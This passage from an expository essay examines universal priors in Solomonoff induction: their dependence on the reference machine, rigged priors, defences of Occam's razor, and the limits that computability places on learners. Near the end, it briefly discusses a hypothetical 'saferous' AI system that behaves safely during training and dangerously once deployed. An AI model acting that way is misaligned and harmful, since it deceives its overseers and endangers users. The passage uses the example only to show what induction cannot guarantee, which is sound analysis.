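This barely affects the regret bound. Since ξ′ gives every string at least a thousandth of the probability that ξ gives it, its total loss can exceed that of ξ by at most log<sub>2</sub> 1000, or about 10 bits, on any data of any length. If the next bit is another 1, ρ loses all its weight, and ξ′ makes the same forecasts as ξ from then on.

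Suppose ξ gives a run of 1,000,001 ones the probability 1/32, a total loss of 5 bits. The rigged prior loses about 0.001 bits on the first million symbols and almost 15 bits on the last. Before the last symbol it has the better record, so anyone choosing between the two learners by past performance would choose the rigged learner. Its extra loss averages about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol over the whole run, but nearly all of its loss comes from one confidently wrong forecast.

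The same argument works for any finite data and any next bit. Some hypothesis prints exactly those data followed by that bit, and by the lemma, some universal prior gives that hypothesis a weight of 0.999. Once the example with 19 inputs is coded as a sequence, the argument applies to it too, so one universal prior assigns near certainty to 0 and another to 9.

The invariance theorem limits how often this can happen. Each forecast that gives the actual bit a probability of a thousandth or less adds at least about 10 bits to the learner's loss. If the original prior would lose 5 bits on the data and the translator is 1,000 bits long, the rigged learner can make at most about 100 such forecasts in total. Like the 1978 bound, the theorem does not determine when these errors occur.

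### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

A learner that starts from a real universal machine can have the rigged prior. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that feeding coin tosses to universal machines gives exactly the same set of priors as choosing positive weights for all the hypotheses, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below.

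One half of the proof derives the weights from the universal machine. The machine's input starts with a codeword for the machine to imitate, and the rest is input for that machine. If the codeword for machine *i* has ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> bits, fair coin tosses produce it with probability 2<sup>−ℓ<sub>*i*</sub></sup>, so this is the weight of the hypothesis computed by machine *i*.

The other half builds a machine from the weights. It splits each weight into powers of two and assigns each part a codeword of matching length. For example, a weight of 3/4 splits into 1/2 and 1/4, which get codewords of 1 bit and 2 bits. As long as the weights add up to at most 1, every part can have its own codeword without any codeword being the beginning of another. The new machine looks up the codeword and simulates the machine it was assigned to.

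In the million-ones example, the machine first reads 10 bits. If they are all ones, it runs the rest of its input on the ordinary machine. Otherwise, it prints a million ones and then zeros forever. The favored hypothesis has weight 1023/1024, or just over 0.999. The translator for the ordinary machine is a string of ten ones, which accounts for the 10 bits of extra loss.

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) shows that the machine's input need not come from fair coin tosses. It can come from any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Varying the machine then yields the same class of priors as before, provided the source doesn't rule out the machine's codewords. If the input comes from a coin that produces a 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 0.35, whereas the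 one-bit program 0 has only 0.1. A program's length no longer determines its weight, but the available priors are the same. The theorem therefore shows that a preference for short programs isn't what sets universal priors apart from others.

The regret bound doesn't even require a universal machine. Wood and colleagues show that some priors dominate every hypothesis in the class although no universal machine generates them. Their example gives the first bit probability 1/2 of being 0 and 1/2 of being 1. A universal machine can't generate this prior because some of its programs never print anything. Those programs have positive probability, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to less than 1.

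No choice of weights can favor every hypothesis, because the weights add up to at most 1. At most 2<sup>100</sup> hypotheses can have a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> or more, so every universal prior gives all but finitely many hypotheses a constant above 100 bits. The machine determines which ones are the exceptions. Advocates of a theorem who say that the constant is small for the sources we care about are making a claim about the weights, and the theorem contains no argument for it.

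### The search for a natural machine

The ten-ones machine looks too contrived for anyone to choose by accident, and Müller's machine looks contrived too. The problem would be much smaller if we could define mathematically what makes a machine contrived, which Müller tried to do. He noticed that his bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the bad one. Perhaps contrived machines are, in general, the ones that are hard to imitate.

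To turn this into a probability for each machine, Müller considers a random walk. Fixing the first input bit of a universal machine gives another machine, which handles its input as the original would after reading that bit. At least one of the two machines obtained this way is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or to either one with equal probability if both are universal, and then repeats. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the long-run share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these shares, would give a single prior that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

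No such stable pattern exists. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1. If the chances of leaving the chain at successive steps were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a walk that entered it would have about a 58% chance of never leaving. So the walk drifts away for good and has no long-run shares. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

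A second, more general proof in the same paper uses computable ways of renaming outputs, such as swapping every 0 and 1. If a renaming is applied to everything a machine prints, the renamed machine is exactly as easy to imitate as the original, relative to machines with the same renaming, so the two must have the same probability. But there are infinitely many renamings, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't add up to 1. Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines sometimes produces stable shares, but renaming turns any such set into another that is just as good. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must leave at least this ambiguity, since renaming the outputs amounts to renaming the things they describe.

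The argument is hard to escape for anyone who wants to rank machines by their relations to one another and nothing else.

Someone who knows what the bits represent can reject most renamings as perverse, but this requires knowledge of the task, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

A more modest proposal is to start from a universal Turing machine (UTM) that seems reasonable and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine". The proposal also accepts some bad machines. The table adds one more example, adapted from a machine that Leike and Hutter use to make an agent indifferent between its actions. It reads a million random bits and uses them to flip or keep each of the first million bits that the ordinary machine would print. The resulting learner treats its first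 million observations as fair coin tosses and learns nothing from them.

| Machine | What is wrong with its prior | Translator for running the ordinary machine on it | Translator for running it on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's bad machine | Gives one random string more than half the weight | 1 bit | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Bit-flipping machine | Learns nothing from the first million bits | 1,000,000 bits | Short |
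| Ten-ones machine | Expects a zero after a million ones | 10 bits | Short |

Requiring short translators in both directions excludes the first two machines but not the third, because "a million ones, then zeros" has a short description. Leike lists similar figures for priors designed to mislead agents. For the dogmatic prior, which makes an agent follow an arbitrary policy, the translator that runs the ordinary machine can be as short as about 10 bits, and for another prior its length is zero.

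Still, the requirement gives a user something to check. If the translator from a proposed machine to a familiar programming language is 5,000 bits long, the learner's total loss is at most 5,000 bits worse than that of a learner based on the familiar language. This bound is informative over a billion observations, where 5,000 bits is negligible, but useless over a hundred.

Averaging over all machines might seem to avoid the choice altogether. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a learner that does this. It gives each universal machine *U*<sub>*i*</sub> a weight *H*(*U*<sub>*i*</sub>), called a hyperprior, and predicts with

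$$P_H(x)=\sum_i H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x).$$

Each prior in this sum is a weighted average of hypotheses, so the weight of a hypothesis ν in the overall average is the sum, over the machines *i*, of *H*(*U*<sub>*i*</sub>) times the weight that machine *i* gives to ν. These weights are also positive and add up to at most 1, so the overall average is an ordinary universal prior, and some single machine generates it.

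Young also proves the converse, that every universal prior (including the rigged one) is an average of this kind for some hyperprior. Averaging makes the rigging almost harmless if the hyperprior gives the ten-ones machine a weight of one in a million and other machines don't favor its hypothesis, but it changes very little if that weight is 0.999. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior in the same way Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

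The method adds a way to learn from many separate sequences. Suppose one source generates all of them independently, and the hyperprior gives the machine for that source a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The learner's total extra loss is then at most 1,000 bits, or an average of at most a tenth of a bit per sequence over 10,000 sequences. As the data come in, weight moves towards machines that fit them, so the learner in effect replaces its reference machine with a better one. But this is ordinary learning from evidence, and it can't help with the first few sequences, when the hyperprior still determines the forecasts.

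### Counting only what every machine agrees on

In later work, Müller gives up the search for a special machine. *Realism about the external world*, written with McQueen, is a debate between a realist and a defender of "Algorithmic Idealism", the view that reality fundamentally consists of observers' momentary states rather than a physical world. In its simplest version, each state is a string of bits, and a universal prior gives the chance of the next bit. Because a law of nature that depended on a programming language would be odd, McQueen and Müller count as predictions of the theory only statements that hold for every universal machine. They also require the machine to stay fixed as the data grow.

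They point out that algorithmic information theory has always worked this way, since its theorems hold for any choice of machine and its probabilities hold up to a constant factor. They also compare the practice with approximation methods in physics that work when some quantity is small, which physicists use successfully without an exact definition of how small it must be.

Fixing the machine in advance rules out Müller's example, in which someone tosses the coins first and then builds the result into the machine. It doesn't rule out the ten-ones machine, which anyone can fix before seeing any data. With that machine, as with every machine, the probability of another 1 approaches 1 as the run of ones grows. For each machine there is a length beyond which the learner confidently expects another 1, but no length works for all machines, because someone can always choose a machine that puts the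 switch to zeros later.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks for the same reason. A string of a million ones is far longer than the translators involved, but the forecast is still wrong. A longer string helps only if it contains enough information to eliminate the hypotheses that a machine happens to favor, and a run of ones contains very little.

A theory about the long run can consistently count only machine-independent statements. But a user who has seen a million ones and must act on the next bit needs a number, and those statements don't provide one. McQueen and Müller admit that the theory "does not quite give you concrete numbers". They advise picking a universal prior, ideally long before an unusual situation arises, and updating it from then on, but this advice doesn't specify which prior to pick.

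## Deciding what could justify the prior's weights

The usual way to pick a universal prior is to take a familiar machine and give more weight to shorter programs. If this choice is only a convention, the resulting forecasts deserve no more trust than those of the ten-ones machine. Defenders of short programs have argued that simple hypotheses lead to the truth, that preferring them makes the search for truth efficient, and that short programs are the ones we can obtain.

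### Simplicity as a guide to truth

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Solomonoff's convergence theorem seems to show that this advice leads to the truth, and Li and Vitányi write in their textbook that compression is "almost always the best strategy" for predictors like his. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument:

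1. Solomonoff's predictors, one for each universal machine, favor continuations of the data that have short descriptions.
2. These predictors converge on the true probabilities in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that favor short descriptions converge on the true probabilities in essentially every case.

"Essentially every case" means every case in which the source is *effective*, i.e. some program can approximate its probabilities from below. Sterkenburg then replaces the first premise with an equivalent one. Since choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights, Solomonoff's predictors are mixtures that give every effective source a positive weight. The argument then shows only that predictors that assume an effective source succeed if the source is effective. Any mixture over a countable list of hypotheses converges if the truth is on its list, whatever positive weights it uses,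 so this success doesn't depend on a preference for short descriptions.

The toy mixture of "all ones", "alternating" and "coin" illustrates this. Its weights were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose we instead give the two patterns 1/100 each and the coin 98/100. If the data are all ones, each observation halves the coin's weight relative to that of "all ones", which has the larger weight after seven observations. The forecasts then converge as before. The total loss is at most 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for the original weights.

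If the source is the coin, the new weights do better than the original ones, with a regret of at most 0.03 bits instead of 2. A defender of the razor could still prefer the original weights because they learn simple patterns quickly, with 1 bit of regret instead of 6.6. But that preference assumes that the patterns we meet will be simple, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

In one sense, every prior must penalise complexity. Its weights add up to at most 1, so they shrink towards zero along any infinite list of hypotheses. Since only finitely many programs have any given length, very long programs always get very little weight. However, hypotheses far enough down any other list also get very little weight, and this doesn't restrict how a prior ranks the first trillion.

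In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg adds that a "simplicity bias" is hardly distinctive, because every predictor has one. Any probability distribution can be turned into a code that gives probable strings short names and improbable strings long ones. For example, a forecaster who assigns one particular sequence a probability of one half can use a code in which that sequence has a one-bit name. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this point and conclude that "simplicity" can describe any preference.

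### Counting hypotheses in learning theory

Computer scientists have a parallel argument from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives *m* labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution, and picks a rule that fits them all. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of new cases.

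A rule with an error rate above ε fits all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. If the learner considers *C* rules, the probability that any bad one fits is at most *C* times that, which is no more than δ once

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln C+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

Fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> rules have descriptions of 20 bits or less. A learner that considers only those rules and finds one that fits needs at most 384 examples to be 99% sure of an error rate of 5% or less. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues built on this reasoning in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*, which proved that an algorithm learns successfully if it reliably finds a fitting rule whose description grows more slowly than the number of examples.

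Description length affects the calculation only through *C*. Two million rules of a billion bits each would need about the same number of examples. Herrmann (2020) turned this into an objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* by proving a similar theorem for an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the *C* most complex rules. If the 1987 theorem justified preferring simple rules, Herrmann's would justify preferring complex ones.

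In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that the two learners are not equivalent. There may be no most complex rule, since descriptions can be arbitrarily long. More importantly, the calculation is useless unless some rule under consideration fits the data. Herrmann thinks both kinds of learner must assume the available rules include good substitutes for the truth. But a learner that starts with the shortest descriptions can keep raising its length limit until it reaches the true rule. Someone who picks two million rules in another way needs a prior reason to think a good one is among them.

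This justifies the algorithms as a technique, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor is a guide to truth. The advantage comes from searching a list that has a beginning, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other discrete measure with a lowest value would work in principle. If we number the rules in an arbitrary order and search from the first, we also reach the true rule eventually, and early if the numbering happens to put it near the start. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a case where most of the rules are enormously long programs, yet the bound still holds because there are so few rules.

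Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the 1987 theorem gives no reason to believe simple rules. They read the paper's remarks about Occam's razor as "decorative prose". Specialists know not to hold such remarks to the standard of the proofs, but readers from other fields can easily miss the difference.

There is still a narrower case for preferring simple *classes* of hypotheses, relative to a model that somebody has already chosen. Sterkenburg (2023) makes it in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, and a 2026 sequel on regularization extends it to methods that give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. If the class is suitably small, a learner's accuracy on its training examples is a good guide to its accuracy on new cases, though both may be poor. In the example with 19 inputs, the two families of 361 functions are equally small, so a preference for small classes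 gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Fewer changes of mind

In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Ockham's razor without assuming that the world is simple. He considers methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, and compares them by how often they pick a false answer, how often they change their answer, and how late those changes come. A method is *efficient* if it minimises all three in the worst case. Kelly proves that a method is efficient if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps that theory for as long as it remains the simplest.

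Suppose a lamp will flash a finite number of times, at unpredictable moments, and a learner has to work out the total. The simplest theory is that there will be no more flashes, so an Occam learner always guesses the number it has seen so far. If there are three flashes, it changes its mind three times.

No method that is sure to find the right total can guarantee fewer changes. An adversary who controls the lamp can keep it dark until the learner announces zero, which the learner must eventually do or it would be wrong forever if the lamp never flashed. The adversary then produces one flash, waits for the learner to announce one, and continues in the same way up to three. A learner that guesses one before any flash can be forced into four changes of mind, because the adversary can wait for it to retreat to zero and then proceed as before. The comparison has to be made separately for each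 total because the number of flashes has no upper limit. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extend the result to methods that make some of their choices at random.

In the note *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi calls Kelly's argument nearly the only defence of the razor that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world, though he doesn't yet find its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* objects that the rules and the adversary seem designed to make the razor come out best. That fairly describes a worst-case theorem, and the objection matters most to someone who expects the world to be less hostile than the adversary.

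The theorem doesn't cover the next observation, which is the larger problem for anyone using the forecasts. After 100 hours of darkness, the Occam learner outputs zero flashes, and no learner can beat its worst-case record even if the lamp flashes in the next minute. Kelly's *A close shave with realism* grants that the simplest theory "may point in the wrong direction in the short run". Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that Kelly's defence can't justify relying on simple theories for practical predictions.

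The theorem also doesn't determine the prior's weights. Suppose two Bayesians both announce the current count after every flash, but one gives "no more flashes" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99. They change their minds at the same moments, so they are equally efficient, but the first may think a flash in the next hour is almost fifty times as likely as the second does.

Kelly's simplicity also differs from program length. According to the summary on Carnegie Mellon University's *Kevin Kelly* page, it reflects how far nature can force a learner through successive revisions. By that standard, a total of 734,891 flashes is simpler than 1,048,576 because it is smaller. But a much shorter program can print 1,048,576, because it equals 2<sup>20</sup>. So even fully accepting the theorem gives no reason to weight programs by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>.

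### Short programs as accessible programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a different kind of reason. Some bias has to come from outside the data, even for evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one of the functions from the example with 19 inputs. Any creature that gives a wrong answer dies. If every function is equally common at the start, creatures that survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the next new input. Real evolution had a head start because molecules form simple circuits more easily than complicated ones, which made some functions more accessible than others.

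Ebtekar and colleagues take the idea of accessibility from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Accessibility depends on what one already has. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, we could send the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line download command or just the words "Text of Hamlet". The three shorter messages work only if the recipient has, respectively, the right software, an internet connection or the play itself. Ebtekar and colleagues call all the information we have our *information vantage point*.

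They represent it as a universal computer *U* with an extra read-only tape *q*, which might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Their predictor *M<sup>q</sup>* is the same as Solomonoff's, except that every program can read the tape. A forecasting system with gigabytes of code then becomes a short hypothesis, because a short program can read the code from the tape and run it.

Their Theorem 3 compares *M<sup>q</sup>* with any rival predictor μ<sub>*p*</sub>, where *p* is the rival's code. Let *L* be the total log loss on the data *x*, and let *M<sup>p,q</sup>* be the same universal predictor with the rival's code added to the tape. Then

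$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; I^q(p:x)+c,\qquad I^q(p:x)=L(M^q,x)-L(M^{p,q},x).$$

The quantity *I<sup>q</sup>*(*p* : *x*) is how many fewer bits the predictor would lose if it could read the rival's code. It measures the information about the data that is in the code but not on the tape. The constant *c* depends only on *U*. The proof uses the fact that a fixed program can run the rival when the rival's code is on the tape, so *M<sup>p,q</sup>* loses at most *c* bits more than the rival does. Subtracting each of these two losses from the loss of *M<sup>q</sup>* gives the theorem.

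If a rival's code contains 1,000 bits of the data that nobody with the tape could have foreseen, the rival can beat *M<sup>q</sup>* by about 1,000 bits. Another rival's code might contain a million random bits unrelated to the data. The older bound, based on program length, allows a million bits of regret against this rival. Theorem 3 improves on that bound by allowing only *c*, because reading the random bits wouldn't help anyone predict the data.

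A second theorem makes it very unlikely that a clever designer could write a rival with a lot of extra information in it. If someone writes a generator *r* bits long, which may read the tape and toss coins to produce the rival's code, the expected extra information is at most *r* bits plus a constant. The probability of exceeding that limit by 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million.

Ebtekar and colleagues infer that no realistic method does much better than *M<sup>q</sup>*. To apply the theorem to human designers, they assume that all physical processes are computable, which makes a designer's thinking an algorithm, and that this algorithm is accessible from the vantage point. But what counts as realistic depends on the tape. If a hospital's predictor has no access to a patient's chart, a nurse who has read the chart is a realistic rival, and under the theorem the nurse can outperform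 the predictor by as much as the chart improves predictions.

### Where the choice of machine goes

Ebtekar and colleagues write that "we need not worry about using the 'wrong' universal computer", because any better one we have access to would be on the tape. This is a good answer for total loss. If the tape contains a Python interpreter, using *U* instead of Python adds only the few bits of loss needed to point to the interpreter.

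Theorem 3 does not justify trusting single forecasts. In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that if the tape holds a finite amount of information, *M<sup>q</sup>* is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine, one with the tape's contents built in, so all the earlier difficulties still apply. If we replace *U* with a ten-ones machine built around it, Theorem 3 still holds, with a constant 10 bits larger, but the new predictor assigns a high probability to a zero after a million ones.

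The proposed remedy is to agree on a minimal shared machine with short translators for the languages people use. This is sensible, and people could probably agree on a machine that nobody would call rigged. But their choice would rest on their own judgment of which machines are reasonable, because the theorem also holds for unreasonable ones.

The rest of the choice is what to write on the tape. Suppose that "print ones forever" takes 10 bits on *U*, and "print as many ones as the number at the start of the tape, then zeros" takes 12. If the tape starts with the number 1,000,000, and we ignore all other hypotheses, the probability of a zero after a million ones is 1/5. If the number is not on the tape, the program has to include it, which makes the program about 20 bits longer and lowers the probability to about one in four million.

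The arrangement of the tape matters as well as its contents. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. Unless the librarians have put a few books somewhere prominent, the library is useless as a source of information, because directions to any one book are as complex as its text. When the librarians choose which books to make prominent, they are deciding what to give more weight.

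Someone must also decide whether past observations belong on the tape or in the data. Suppose a predictor has seen a long run of zeros. If the run counts as data, the probability of a 1 next approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the run is on the tape and the predictor starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive number, however long the run. The two predictors have the same information and Theorem 3 covers both, but it limits the regret in each new episode separately for the predictor that starts afresh, and the total regret over all episodes for the one that continues.

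Unlike the argument from truth, accessibility gives the weights a purpose. The regret bound is tighter for hypotheses with more weight, and the total weight is limited. It makes sense to assign it to methods we could have used instead, since those are the ones we would regret having passed over. This is a reason to choose certain weights if the goal is low regret, but not a reason to think the favored hypotheses are true.

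The goal also has to be low log loss. The corresponding guarantee is false if we count wrong guesses instead. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, and neither contains significant information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural and suggest that a modified bound may hold, but leave it to future work.

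They also don't promise accurate predictions. They prove a bound for computable sources, in which the extra loss depends on how complex the source is relative to the tape, but they regard it as weak because nothing we know limits how complex the world may be. One of their examples is an AI system that gives safe responses throughout its training. For any condition that holds during training and ends at deployment, "saferous" means safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards. The training data fit "saferous" as well as they fit "safe". A prior based on accessibility favors "safe" by roughly the number of bits needed to describe the condition, which may be only a few if the tape happens to contain the deployment date.

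## Comparing the ideal learner with one that can be built

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and a set of weights, the theorems would still describe Solomonoff's mixture *M*, which no computer can calculate. Any learner that can be built is a different one, and its user needs to know which guarantees carry over to it. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam limits how many can.

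### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules. Sterkenburg restates Putnam's argument as a conflict between two requirements for a universal method, which should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should itself be computable.

Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of ½ or less. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the program calculates probabilities only to a chosen precision, a threshold of 0.51 avoids having to recognise an exact tie, and the argument hardly changes. The sequence is computable because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines that pick the less likely bit.

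The predictor loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence, which is no better than guessing by coin toss. A competing program that prints the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

The defeating sequence can be simple. If a predictor gives every bit a probability of ½ and we break ties in favor of 0, the sequence is all zeros. A learner with a uniform prior over coin biases forecasts by Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* ones in *n* bits. This probability starts at ½, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to ½. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and the rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above ½.

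One could add the defeating sequence to the predictor's hypotheses. But the result is another computable predictor, with a defeating sequence of its own.

The same reasoning shows that no program can compute a mixture of all computable probability rules. If one could, the mixture's defeating sequence would be computable, so one of the mixture's own hypotheses would describe it. If that hypothesis had a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the regret bound would limit the mixture's total loss to 100 bits, but the loss would be at least 101 bits after 101 steps.

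### Letting programs stall

Solomonoff's 1964 paper also contains a way around the contradiction, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. Functions on whole numbers give the simplest illustration. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, … that give an answer for every input. Then *g*(*n*) = *f<sub>n</sub>*(*n*) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce such a list. If we also allow functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, a program can list them all, because every program then counts. The function *g* is now on the list, at some position *k*, so if *g*(*k*) had a value, it would have to equal *g*(*k*) + 1. The contradiction disappears because the program for *g* runs forever on input *k*, so *g*(*k*) has no value.

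For sequences, the wider class consists of programs that turn coin tosses into bits and may stop printing at any point. The probabilities for the next bit can therefore add up to less than 1, as they can with *M*, and a rule that allows this is called a *semimeasure*. The semimeasures in this class are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approach their values from below. A program can do this for *M* by running all other programs in parallel and adding 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to its estimate each time one of ℓ bits has printed *x*. The estimate never falls, and it converges on *M*(*x*). Since *M* is lower semicomputable, it belongs to the class it dominates. Putnam's argument rules out a computable measure that dominates all computable measures.

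However, the learner's forecast is the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), and the estimates of both numbers keep rising. Suppose that after an hour the estimates are 0.009 for *x*1 and 0.010 for *x*, so the forecast is 0.9. If the learner then finds programs that print *x*0 and have a total weight of 0.020, the estimate for *x* rises to 0.030 and the forecast drops to 0.3. Later discoveries may raise it again.

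*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can approach these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. If a program could do it, we could show the learner ones until the program confirmed that the probability of another 1 was above ½, then show it a 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones would end, because an endless run would be a computable continuation, which the learner would come to expect. The whole sequence would therefore be computable, but the learner would favor the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts the guarantee that it converges on every computable sequence.

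The forecasts are only *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right value, but the user can never tell how far off they are. Leike and Hutter note that one can stop such a program at any time, and that its answer will be close if it "ran long enough (which we do not know)". They also examine two ways to correct for the missing probability.

| Quantity | The best a program can do |
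|---|---|
| *M*'s probability for a string | Approach it from below |
| *M*'s forecast for the next bit | Approach it in the limit, with no known error |
| The forecast after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 | Approach it in the limit, with no known error |
| The forecast after discarding programs that stop printing | For some reference machines, not even approach it in the limit |

Anyone who uses such an approximation has to stop it and act on the current estimate. As Sterkenburg points out, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without a computable stopping rule, no machine can carry out the procedure.

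A learner that can be built can still have a guarantee, but against fewer competitors. One example is a mixture of all programs of up to 20 bits, where each program gets a million steps per forecast and is treated as forecasting ½ if it hasn't answered by then. This mixture is computable and takes up to about two trillion steps per forecast. If a program of ℓ bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the mixture's regret against each of these time-limited programs is at most 20 bits, by the same dominance proof as before. The sequence that defeats the mixture must lie outside the class, or the bound would be false. A user can then ask which competitors the guarantee still covers.

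### Convergence or approximation, but not both

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the problem of machine dependence by appealing to convergence, and the problem of incomputability by appealing to approximation. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they can't use both answers at once.

Two Solomonoff priors converge because each dominates the other, which means they assign probability zero to the same events. Computable approximations can differ on this because, by Putnam's argument, each assigns probability zero to its own defeating sequence, while another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. In that case, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not guarantee that the two will merge.

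For example, one forecaster might be certain that the data come from a fair coin, while another divides its prior equally between a fair coin and a source that produces only zeros. If the data are all zeros, the first forecaster always gives the next bit a ½ probability of being zero, while the second gives it a 99.95% probability after only ten bits. As the zeros continue, the forecasters' disagreement about the infinite future approaches the maximum. The second forecaster initially gives this outcome a probability of ½.

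The disagreement can come from different reference machines or from different approximations of the same machine. Accepting only approximations that agree about which events are possible would restore convergence, but they would all rule out the same computable sequences, even though a universal prior was supposed to allow every computable sequence.

A defender can reply that the approximation is only a tool for calculating and that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, because such an agent seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. Even if one could, the reply wouldn't help the machine's user, who relies on forecasts whose distance from the ideal is unknown.

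The dilemma shows that two sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but not that they will disagree about any data we are likely to meet. The convergence theorem doesn't settle whether they will, so we would need to test it.

### How much a computable learner misses

For each predictor, Putnam's argument constructs one sequence on which it fails. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, asks how common such failures are. He starts with learners that guess each bit outright, and counts a learner as successful on a sequence if the fraction of its guesses that are wrong tends to zero. A computable learner succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many. Because these two infinities are the same size, Belot compares the sets using the game in which two players take turns extending a string, and requires the second player to follow a computable strategy.

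The second player can always make the learner fail. The second player doubles the length of whatever string the first player leaves, choosing each new bit to be the opposite of the learner's guess. After each of these turns, at least half of all the guesses so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes never tends to zero. Any given computable learner therefore masters only a topologically rare subset, even of the computable sequences. Belot proves a similar result for learners that give probabilities.

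Choosing a learner also involves trade-offs. If we reverse every guess a learner makes, the new learner succeeds only where the old one fails. Any learner can also be improved without giving up any of its successes. Given a list of additional sequences that one program can generate, we can build a second learner that follows the first sequence on the list that still fits the data. A combined learner then switches between the original and the second learner after each mistake. If either of them would eventually stop making mistakes, so will the combination. As Putnam put it, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", because this improvement can be repeated forever.

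A learner can learn to predict more sequences if it is allowed to sometimes give no answer. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a sequence is *self-describing* if it starts with *k* ones and a zero and is the output of program *k*. A learner can predict such a sequence perfectly by reading off *k* and running that program. But on other data, it may pick a program that never prints the next bit, and then it waits forever. Belot shows that no computable learner that always answers can learn to predict all the self-describing sequences. A learner that uses a semimeasure makes the same trade-off, covering more sequences but risking giving no answer.

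As with Belot's charge of pride, what is topologically rare need not be improbable. The second player in the game is an opponent with a copy of the learner's code, whereas a natural process like the weather doesn't work against the learner. The result does show that no computable learner succeeds in most computable worlds, in the topological sense of "most", so a defence of a particular learner has to depend on which worlds are likely.

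### A computable method that gets there eventually

Some computable algorithms have very broad guarantees, but only in the limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, while a slower process proves theorems one at a time. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits, provided the trader computes its strategy in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days of trading).

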